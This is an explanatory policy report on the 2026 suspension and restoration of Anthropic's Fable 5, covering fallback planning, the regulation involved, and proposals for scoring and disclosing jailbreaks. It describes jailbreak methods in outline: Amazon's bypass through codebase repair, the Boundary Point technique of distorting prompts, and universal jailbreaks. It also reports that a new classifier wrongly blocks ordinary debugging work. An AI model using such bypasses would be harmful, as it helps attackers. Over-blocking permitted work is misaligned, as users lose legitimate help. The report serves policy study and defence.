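The company's AWS bill should not include requests that Fable 5 never answered. The company could ask AWS for a service credit, but cloud companies' uptime guarantees normally exclude suspensions that the contract allows and provide only credit against later bills. Even a full refund of the company's spending on Fable 5 would be about $6,000.

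It could sue the government, as Legion LegalTech did, but it could hardly expect a ruling by Monday.

If the company promised its own customers a reliable service and made no exception for the loss of a supplier, it has to pay them credits that it can't recover from anyone.

#### What it can do by Monday

The company first has to stop the retries, which waste time and make the fault look temporary. It then has to find every part of its software that calls Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check for aliases and automatic routing as well as the model's full name, since a program set to use the newest model might call Fable 5 without naming it.

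The company can then switch to Opus 4.8 on the same platform, possibly within minutes if the software accepts another model. It still has to check the results, which it could do on Saturday by running a few hundred old claims through Opus 4.8 and having staff compare the summaries with those they had already approved. It should also check what it has promised its customers about the model it uses and where their data goes. Data retention is unlikely to be an obstacle, because Opus 4.8 did not have Fable 5's 30-day storage requirement.

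On Sunday the company can tell its customers what has changed. Tokenmixai also recommends recording which model the software requested and which one answered, so that the company can trace errors later. If this goes well, the service is running again by Monday night, after three lost days.

#### What a tested second model would have saved

The company lost $18,000 in sales over those three days. If Opus 4.8 had been ready to take over on Friday night, the company could have made those sales for $3,000 in model fees. The second model would therefore have been worth $15,000, or $5,000 a day, provided customers accepted its work.

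Suppose an engineer takes ten days at $800 a day to build and test the switch, and the company then runs 200 test claims through Opus 4.8 every week. The engineer's work would cost $8,000 once, and the weekly tests $10,400 a year. The second model would pay for itself after slightly less than four days of outage in the first year and about two days in later years. On these figures, avoiding the losses from the June suspension alone would not quite have covered the first year's cost.

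The calculation leaves out customers who would have cancelled, and those cancellations could easily matter more than the lost sales. It also leaves out ordinary faults, such as the errors that affected Fable 5 in Copilot for four and a half hours on 16 July. At their worst, they affected nearly a third of requests, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). Users could avoid the errors by choosing another model.

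The best backup model for a company depends on the kind of failure it fears. Another route to Fable 5 would have been useless in June because every route closed at the same time. Opus 4.8 on Bedrock was the easiest backup for losing one model, but it would not have helped a company that lost access to all of Anthropic's models or to its own AWS account. A model from another developer, bought through another cloud, would cover both cases, but it would need more testing because it is likely to respond differently to the same instructions. Most small companies would probably do best to use Opus 4.8 as their first backup and keep a less thoroughly tested model from another developer on another cloud.

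### Rules that require a plan

European Union law requires banks to do some of this planning. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers digital and data services that a firm receives through computer systems on a continuing basis. Although it doesn't name AI models, that description is broad enough to include a model on Bedrock.

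DORA's strictest requirements concern services that support a "critical or important function", meaning roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. For these functions, a firm must:

1. have a continuity plan and test it at least once a year
2. prepare a way out of each such service, including an alternative and a plan for moving to it
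3. consider, before signing, how easily it could replace the supplier
4. have a contract that sets notice periods and a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service going

A single model therefore matters under DORA if a critical function depends on it. A bank would probably need a tested replacement for Fable 5 if it uses the model to decide which payments to block as fraudulent, but probably not if it uses the model to draft advertisements.

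A bank could have satisfied the obvious reading of these rules by planning for the failure of AWS as a whole, but that plan would not have helped in June, when AWS kept running and one model became unavailable. A transition period would not have helped either, because Anthropic could not lawfully have kept serving a European bank while the order was in force. The tested alternative is the useful part of DORA in such a case.

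European supervisors can also oversee the most important technology suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI. American bank regulators issued guidance in 2023 that recommends similar planning for suppliers, but it is not legally binding.

### The case for acting without notice

A company that announces a shutdown in advance also warns attackers. If Anthropic had told customers on Friday afternoon that Fable 5 would close on Saturday, anyone with a working jailbreak would have had a day to use it, and others would have known to look for one. Giving notice before closing a single account carries a similar risk, because its owner could finish an attack or open new accounts first.

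This argument is strong when attackers are already using a flaw to do serious damage, but weaker for a finding like Amazon's. If Anthropic was right that cheaper models could do the same work, a day's warning would have helped attackers very little. But the order took effect at once, so Anthropic could not choose to give that warning.

Once access stops, a developer or cloud platform no longer needs secrecy and can give customers useful information without helping an attacker. It could tell customers in the error message that the model is suspended and that retrying won't help, name the closest substitute, and say whether the reason is a legal order, a security problem or the customer's own conduct. It could also email account administrators and promise an update at a fixed time, even if there may be nothing new to report.

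Some customers, such as a hospital or power company that depends on a model, might need a private warning before access is suspended, even if only an hour ahead. The developer could give one to organisations it has already checked. Because the warning could leak, this makes sense only where suddenly losing the model could hurt people.

Cloud platforms could also let each customer test its fallback before a real suspension, with a switch that makes one model return the suspension error to that customer alone for an hour.

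## How access was restored, 13 June to 1 July 2026

The US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, after two weeks of talks with Anthropic. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique Amazon's researchers had used, and had promised officials earlier access to its models and faster warning of misuse. The classifier probably changed little for attackers, who could get the same help from other models. The promises may matter more, though none appears legally enforceable.

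### Two weeks of talks

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to the Commerce Department for talks on 15 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Holds Talks With US in Bid to Lift Curbs* (2026). CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director took part, and Lutnick dialled in from the G7 summit in France. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reports that Commerce was willing to let Fable 5 return if Anthropic resolved the jailbreak concern, but that the two sides disagreed about whether it was valid.

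Officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Lutnick had left this condition out of his letter, and officials now gave it only in loose terms. Nobody has said publicly what result would have satisfied them, such as a share of attempts that the safeguards had to block.

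Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials. Amodei, who had resisted withdrawing Fable 5 on 12 June, took a hands-off role, and people familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this reduced friction. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that by 18 June the company and the White House had begun drafting a joint framework for assessing security risks.

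On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners" without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the permission covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. It also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

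Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using it, because they could check a list of organisations. Amazon's bypass was also irrelevant to Mythos 5, which lacked the safeguard that Amazon had bypassed. The exemption covered the listed organisations' foreign staff, so Anthropic no longer had to check anyone's nationality. But the government could probably have written the same exemption into its original order.

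The list left out many defenders. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the newly approved partners were American. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports complaints that the government's choice of partners was unfair and opaque.

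Lutnick had not changed the controls on Fable 5. For the next four days, his letters, read literally, allowed Anthropic's foreign staff, such as a Canadian engineer, to use the model with fewer safeguards but not Fable 5, whose safeguards needed repair.

Fable 5 took longer to return because more agencies had to agree. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on 27 June the NSA and the Pentagon, which Anthropic was fighting in court, had not yet approved its return, although other agencies had judged it safe. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June. Anthropic has not said when it finished the new classifier, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 18 days was spent repairing the safeguards and how much was spent getting officials to agree.

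| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 to 12 June | Any customer | Vetted organisations in Project Glasswing |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From 1 July | Any customer, with cloud platforms following | Approved US institutions first, then others |

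The government kept an informal say over Mythos 5 after dropping the licence requirement. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials on extending access to its other domestic and foreign partners.

### The new classifier

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, as with Fable 5's other classifiers. Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gave the figure as 99.9 per cent, more than Anthropic claimed.

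The figure covers only that one technique, not all jailbreaks. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts or say whether its testers had reworded the prompts to get round the new classifier. Other narrow jailbreaks almost certainly exist. CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes an earlier test of Anthropic's defences in which more than 1,700 hours of attacks produced narrow jailbreaks but no universal one (CNAS, 2026).

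A persistent attacker could also keep trying. If 1 per cent of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The company's monitoring might also catch somebody who sent the same kind of request 100 times.

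The change looks even smaller because the fallback is Opus 4.8, which had matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's own tests of the tasks in Amazon's report. When the new classifier blocks a user, the older model may give the same help.

The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic did not say how much more often. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. On that list, debugging counts as benign, and finding flaws that other models can already find counts as low-risk. Anthropic would therefore prefer to allow much of the work that the new classifier blocks.

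The exploit code in Amazon's report is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work. The July list classes exploit development as high-risk, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that standard, the safeguards failed in one case, even if a cheaper model could have written the same code.

Anthropic later reported that the safeguards on Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5's had at launch, though they still triggered more often than those on another of its models, Opus 5.

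### What CAISI found

Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed, which makes the order harder to justify. But CAISI does not appear to have published a report on Fable 5's safeguards, so the only source for its verdict is Anthropic, which benefits from it. Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which confirms the approval but not the test results behind it.

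CAISI may not have been free to publish its model evaluations. Officials reportedly told it to stop publishing them days after Trump signed his executive order on AI in early June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, named Cairncross as one of those officials. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised the reports with Cairncross on the day the controls ended.

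CAISI still published some assessments, at least of Chinese models. In July, it and its British counterpart released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a new model from Moonshot AI. One test gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and measured how far they could turn each into an attack. The most capable models succeeded completely on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results don't show how hard those safeguards are to break.

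CAISI's results support part of the government's case. Anthropic had shown that an earlier Kimi model could match Fable 5 on the easy tasks in Amazon's report, but CAISI found that the best models were far ahead of Kimi K3 on difficult tasks. Strong safeguards on those models therefore keep valuable capabilities from attackers.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic announced four commitments to the government on 30 June. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which Thomas and colleagues saw, also listed what the company had agreed to. The two lists only partly overlap.

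| Commitment | What Anthropic said it would do | Related promise in Lutnick's letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early access | Let officials test major new models and their safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff on hand | Work with the government on protocols for future models |
| Information sharing | Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share the new safeguards and its threat reports | Tell the government about malicious activity |
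| Joint research | Set up dedicated teams and provide a "significant" amount of computing power | None reported |
| Common standard | Work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers | Work on protocols |

Lutnick's letter also recorded a promise to detect and address security risks proactively.

Anthropic made its four commitments in a blog post and left important terms undefined, including what counts as a significant jailbreak and how soon officials would hear of one. A court would be unlikely to enforce them. The promises in Lutnick's letter carry more weight, because he reserved the right to require a licence again if Anthropic broke them. He also reserved that right in case circumstances changed, so Anthropic could keep every promise and still need a licence again.

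Anthropic described the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It had already worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years.

### The executive order of 2 June

Much of what Anthropic promised follows the executive order Trump had signed before Fable 5's launch, published as White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, with the director of the NSA deciding which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

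- ask officials whether a model it was developing met that definition
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. Press accounts often describe the period as a review before public release.

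Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, together with the security agencies and willing companies. Its members would coordinate the search for flaws in ordinary software, check what they found and decide which flaws to repair first. Anthropic promised to take part. The clearinghouse would help with the thousands of flaws that a model like Mythos can find, but it would not judge jailbreaks, so it would not have settled the argument over Amazon's report.

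The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. It also leaves the departments' existing legal powers intact, and Lutnick used one of them ten days later. S&P Global reported that Kessler's remark in July about BIS's "tools" concerned companies that did not follow the order's pathway. A developer is free to decline the pathway, but the departments might then use their existing powers.

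There were also doubts about who would do the testing. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, pointed out that the administration had cut a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies in charge. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the order assigned work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

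OpenAI tried a version of this process before the agencies had finished designing it. It had shown the government its new models, led by GPT-5.6 Sol, before launching them. On 26 June, hours before Anthropic announced the partial return of Mythos 5, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would get the models at first. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 partners and that the administration had approved them. OpenAI did not name them.

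OpenAI's own rules did not require it to hold Sol back. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own, and OpenAI concluded that it had not reached the highest risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release. It objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that this would keep the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

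Quartz (2026) pointed out that the government's request went further than the executive order. The order let companies voluntarily give officials early access, but OpenAI ended up with a customer list that the government controlled. CAISI did the evaluation, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, and the limit ended in July.

This was a withheld release, so it did far less damage than the suspension of Fable 5. But it shared the weakness of the Mythos 5 list, in that officials chose who got access without published criteria. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, complained that the administration was deciding company by company with no law, process or oversight.

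### Did the pressure produce a real fix?

In September Lutnick told Axios (*Lutnick*, 2026) that the administration trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked." Without the order, Anthropic might well have left the bypass unfixed, since it regarded most of what Amazon's researchers had obtained as harmless. By the end of June it had blocked the technique, announced a scheme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and begun setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. The Center for AI Safety, like Sacks, thought an easy way past Fable 5's safeguards could be a security risk.

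The long withdrawal may have achieved only a small change. Bove (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the return had in effect restored the situation from before the order. Anthropic can also update its classifiers while a model stays on sale, so it did not need to switch Fable 5 off to make the repair. According to Johnson, Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, said on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

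Neither side's satisfaction with the outcome is good evidence. Lutnick had reason to present the order as a success, and Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had reason to reach an agreement whether or not the flaw was serious.

On the technical question, the evidence better supports the second reading. Anthropic blocked one technique, which had given Amazon's researchers nothing they could not get from weaker models. The block also makes Fable 5 refuse ordinary programming work more often. This assessment could change if the government published evidence that the bypass worked on harder targets.

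The pressure probably achieved more in the government's dealings with AI companies. Anthropic had already spent ten weeks helping officials develop the approach in the executive order, so it might have offered much of the same cooperation without it. But OpenAI agreed to hold back a finished model without a formal order, two weeks after access to its main competitor's model was suspended.

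## A scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, July 2026

In early July 2026, just after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft 0-to-4 scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anthropic had written on 30 June that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for when to act. The scale gives developers and governments common terms, but Anthropic and the US government would still have scored Amazon's finding very differently. Anthropic did not say that any score would lead it to withdraw a model.

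Developers need a way to rank jailbreaks because they can't expect to stop them all. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof published in June by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt.

### The four categories of cyber use

Anthropic published the scale with a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. The list sorts computer security requests into four categories by how much they would help attackers and how much they would help defenders.

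| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removing stolen data, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
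| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, asking about past flaws | Allow |

Defenders regularly do some of the prohibited work, such as testing whether an intruder could get past their own security software. Anthropic blocks it anyway because it thinks attackers would gain far more from it than defenders would. A request for high-risk work could come from a hired tester or a criminal, and a classifier that reads only the request can't determine who is asking or whether the system's owner has agreed. Anthropic therefore expects to block high-risk work until it can limit access to people it has checked.

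Some of the boundaries are narrow. For instance, debugging malware is prohibited but taking it apart to see how it works is benign, even though both may start with a user pasting in a malicious program.

Anthropic treats the search for software flaws as high-risk or low-risk depending on what other companies' models can do. It wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other model can find, but let it find those that many models can, so that defenders can repair them. A task can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model, even if Fable 5 has not changed. Anthropic uses the same comparison to score jailbreaks.

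### How the scoring works

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what an attacker gets from it, and the other two describe how soon it could cause real harm.

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0: no gain | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
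| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | 0: a single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | 0: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

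The scale scores capability gain, which concerns expertise in hacking, separately from ease of weaponization, which concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak that needs weeks of expert prompting but then produces a first-rate attack would score high on capability gain and low on ease. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker may still need a specialist, for example to pick out the five real flaws among a hundred that a model reports.

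The assessor then works out the level.

1. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or "informational".
2. Otherwise, the assessor scores the other three axes and adds up all four numbers.
3. The sum falls into a band, which gives a provisional level. Above 0, the levels are low, medium, high and critical.
4. The assessor may raise the provisional level but may not lower it.

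Anthropic stops scoring a jailbreak if it adds no capability, because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains nothing from it, however easy or versatile it is. Without this rule, a well-known trick for extracting textbook material could still score points on the other three axes. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic rated a harmless database attack from common tutorials CJS-0, the bottom of the scale, and a publicly shared prompt that disabled a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks CJS-4, the top.

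Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, and calls the scale logarithmic "in spirit". Adding scores on a logarithmic scale is equivalent to multiplying the things they measure. This suits jailbreaks, because one that is twice as useful to attackers and available to twice as many of them is roughly four times as dangerous. But a score of 0 on such a scale normally means "multiply by one", so Anthropic needs the separate stopping rule for a lack of capability gain to cancel the other scores.

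Anthropic gives three main reasons for raising a level: one output may be dangerous enough by itself, there may be no quick fix, or attackers may be able to combine the jailbreak with another unrepaired weakness. The ban on lowering a level probably guards against a developer playing down an embarrassing result. But it offers little protection if the developer also assigns the original scores, because the developer can start with a low score for capability gain.

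### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

To illustrate the comparison with existing tools, Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library. The flaw let attackers take control of a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text.

Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021 and again today. It assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw in 2021, so the model would have given an attacker something new and the jailbreak would have rated above CJS-0. Today the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, so the same finding has a capability gain of 0 and the jailbreak rates CJS-0.

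The 2021 case also shows why an assessor may need to raise a level. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, because it worked on a single vulnerability. If a trusted researcher kept the technique secret, it would also score 0 for discoverability. Its total would then be at most 4 for capability gain plus its score for ease, even though the flaw exposed servers all over the world. Anthropic lists a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level.

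Log4Shell itself is still dangerous. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way of rating software flaws, gives it 10 out of 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied* records an estimate of 97.6 per cent for Log4Shell in February 2024, higher than for 99.998 per cent of published flaws. The jailbreak is still rated CJS-0 because that rating covers only what the jailbreak adds. Attackers can use Log4Shell to break into an unpatched server, but they don't need a jailbroken model to learn about it.

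### The Amazon finding, scored twice

The same method shows where Anthropic and the government disagreed in June. The scores in the next table are the author's illustration, not ratings by either side. The first column is based on Anthropic's report that much weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5. The second is based on the claim by White House adviser David Sacks that the bypass gave access to Mythos's hacking abilities.

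| Axis | Anthropic's account | Government's account | Reason for the scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 | Nothing new, or expert-level hacking |
| Breadth | 1 | 2 | Several flaws of a routine kind, or many kinds of hacking |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 1 | People had to do part of the work by hand |
| Discoverability | 1 | 1 | Researchers found it within two days but did not publish it |
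| Result | Scoring stops: CJS-0 | Sum of 8 | |

If the government conceded the point on breadth, its total would fall only from 8 to 7, but if it conceded on capability gain, the result would be CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about capability gain, the first axis. An experiment like the one Mowshowitz proposed, on flaws that weaker models cannot exploit, would help determine that score.

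Two careful assessors could also agree on the facts but score the other axes differently, and so reach different totals. In its June statement, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. Anyone might think of that, which points to a full score for discoverability, but Amazon kept its method confidential, which points to 0. On ease, Willison quotes Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read Amazon's report, as saying that the researchers used a "multistep and manual process" to turn the answers into scripts that tested the repairs. That suggests a low score, even though the prompt itself was simple.

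### Could the scale decide a suspension?

Anthropic's draft does not include a severity level at which the company would withdraw a model. On 30 June, Anthropic had given an example of the worst class of jailbreak, in which attackers use one to devastate power grids or banking systems. It promised to start "deploying preliminary mitigations" in such a case as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Those mitigations could include a shutdown, but Anthropic did not say so.

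The decision to suspend a model arguably shouldn't depend on the jailbreak's severity level alone. If Anthropic can block a critical jailbreak within an hour by updating a classifier, customers need not lose the model. A less serious jailbreak that will take months to fix might be a better reason to suspend it. A suspension rule would therefore have to combine the level with the expected time to a fix. It would also have to consider whether attackers are already using the jailbreak, which none of the four axes measures.

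CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposed a rival scheme on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry and judge it on four axes:

- **universality**: whether it works for one prompt, one subject or several subjects
- **depth**: whether it works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself
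- **unlocks**: how dangerous the resulting output is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere
- **diffusion**: how many people can obtain or reproduce it

Depth is a useful addition. According to CNAS, the AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long, autonomous tasks within days. The extended version is more worrying because a model that carries out a whole attack can do more damage than one that answers a question about it.

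CNAS also lists cutting off public access as a possible response, after patching, broader safeguard repairs, and user identity checks. However, it does not say how serious a jailbreak would have to be to warrant each response.

The two proposals also differ over who scores a jailbreak. Under Anthropic's draft the developer does, and a researcher who thinks the score is too low has no way to appeal. CNAS would have the government do it instead, which would help the researcher but not necessarily the developer. White House officials said they had consulted the NSA before the June order, so under the CNAS proposal Anthropic would have faced an assessor that had already taken part in the dispute.

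Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will lack credibility, and suggests that an independent standards group should own it instead, such as OWASP, which is known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, whose founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Resilient Cyber's author is also a founding member, so the recommendation is not neutral, but the objection to self-scoring is sound.

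### The moving baseline

The comparison with existing tools makes sense because blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere mostly inconveniences defenders. But the industry knows that this baseline will change. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. The Forum's earlier *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called how to choose a baseline an open question.

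Weak safeguards at one company risk lowering the scores of jailbreaks found in other companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that researchers who ran the same attacks on four frontier models found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest and none for the two strongest. If an assessor counts everything that people can get from the weakest models as already available, a new jailbreak of the strongest may score 0.

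Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and researchers jailbreak both to get a kind of help with attacks that no earlier tool could provide. The first jailbreak scores high. If the assessor then counts the first model as an existing tool, the second jailbreak scores 0, even though it gives attackers another source of the same help. The second company could justify leaving its vulnerability open by arguing that the first model has one too. Once the first company fixed its model, the second jailbreak would become serious again and someone would have to rescore it.

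The Log4Shell example makes the moving baseline look safer than it is, because by the time every scanner could detect that flaw, defenders also had a fix for it. When several new models can find unreported flaws, attackers gain that ability at once, while defenders still have to find and fix each flaw. An assessor could allow for this by adding a capability to the baseline only after defenders have had time to use it. Anthropic's draft includes no such delay.

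0DIN, a bug-bounty scheme for AI models, treats the same situation differently. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that depends on how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the output is. A technique that works on every company's model therefore scores higher, whereas under CJS it could score lower if the assessor counts the other jailbroken models as existing tools. 0DIN's approach is better for spotting a weakness the whole industry shares, and Anthropic's is better for judging whether withdrawing one model would achieve anything.

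Discoverability also changes over time, but in the opposite direction, as jailbreaks become easier to find. CNAS describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method the AISI developed in February 2026. An attacker normally learns little from a model that refuses every harmful prompt. With this method, the attacker randomly distorts the prompts until some get through, then adjusts the attack text so that more get through, gradually removing the distortion until the original prompts work too. In April the AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. A technique that scored 0 because it took months to find could deserve a much higher score a year later.

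### What two decades of scoring software flaws suggest

CVSS, which Anthropic cites as a comparable standard, is partly a warning. It gave software companies, security teams and regulators a common language, but many organisations then used the severity score alone to decide which flaws to repair first. Resilient Cyber cites research that found this no better than choosing flaws at random, because the score does not show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether anyone can reach the affected system. Resilient Cyber also reports that EPSS can achieve the same reduction in risk with an eighth of the repair work.

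The US government has also stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS. It now uses a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in which staff decide how urgently to act by answering questions about a flaw and its setting. The *SSVC Calculator* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, includes questions about possible harm, up to multiple deaths or the collapse of a financial system.

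A jailbreak's danger also depends on where the model is used. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with a model that can change a company's live systems without supervision. The same jailbreak could be a nuisance in the first and a disaster in the second, but CJS would give it the same score. A cloud platform that knows which customers have connected the model to sensitive systems could cut off access for only those customers.

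Unlike traditional software makers, an AI developer such as Anthropic can search its stored traffic to estimate how many people have used a newly reported jailbreak. This estimate would supply much of the information missing from CJS, but outsiders would have to trust it unless Anthropic let someone else check it.

### How outsiders report jailbreaks

A jailbreak has to reach the developer before anyone can score it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue that many researchers have no good way to report one. They object that many companies have no official channel for jailbreaks, that most existing channels require broad non-disclosure agreements, and that developers grade the reports themselves by rules they don't publish.

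In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed Elon Musk's xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no way to describe a technique or track a report there. Google says fixing such problems takes long-term work across several fields. The researchers dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

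Companies also have reasons not to investigate jailbreaks too closely. A written record of a dangerous weakness could help someone sue them later, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines a claim that a model withstood outside testing.

As of June, Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty excluded jailbreaks, and the company asked people to email them instead. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays researchers accepted into it up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak and gives them free access to a model for testing. Anthropic grades the reports at its own discretion, and participants may not disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed.

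After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic launched a much more open programme on the reporting platform HackerOne. Anyone can submit a hacking jailbreak for Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same technique to other companies. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the programme doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government's order, since biological and chemical risks are at least as severe as hacking risks.

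They want developers to make four changes soon:

- limit non-disclosure agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts, and let researchers inform governments and other affected companies
- publish the grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals, with senior managers signing off any decision to overrule the expert
- accept reports all year and for every serious kind of harm
- share data on jailbreaks and repairs with other developers regularly

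They would like an independent clearinghouse to eventually receive reports, grade them, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The clearinghouse would coordinate disclosure of jailbreaks as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988. In July, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process.

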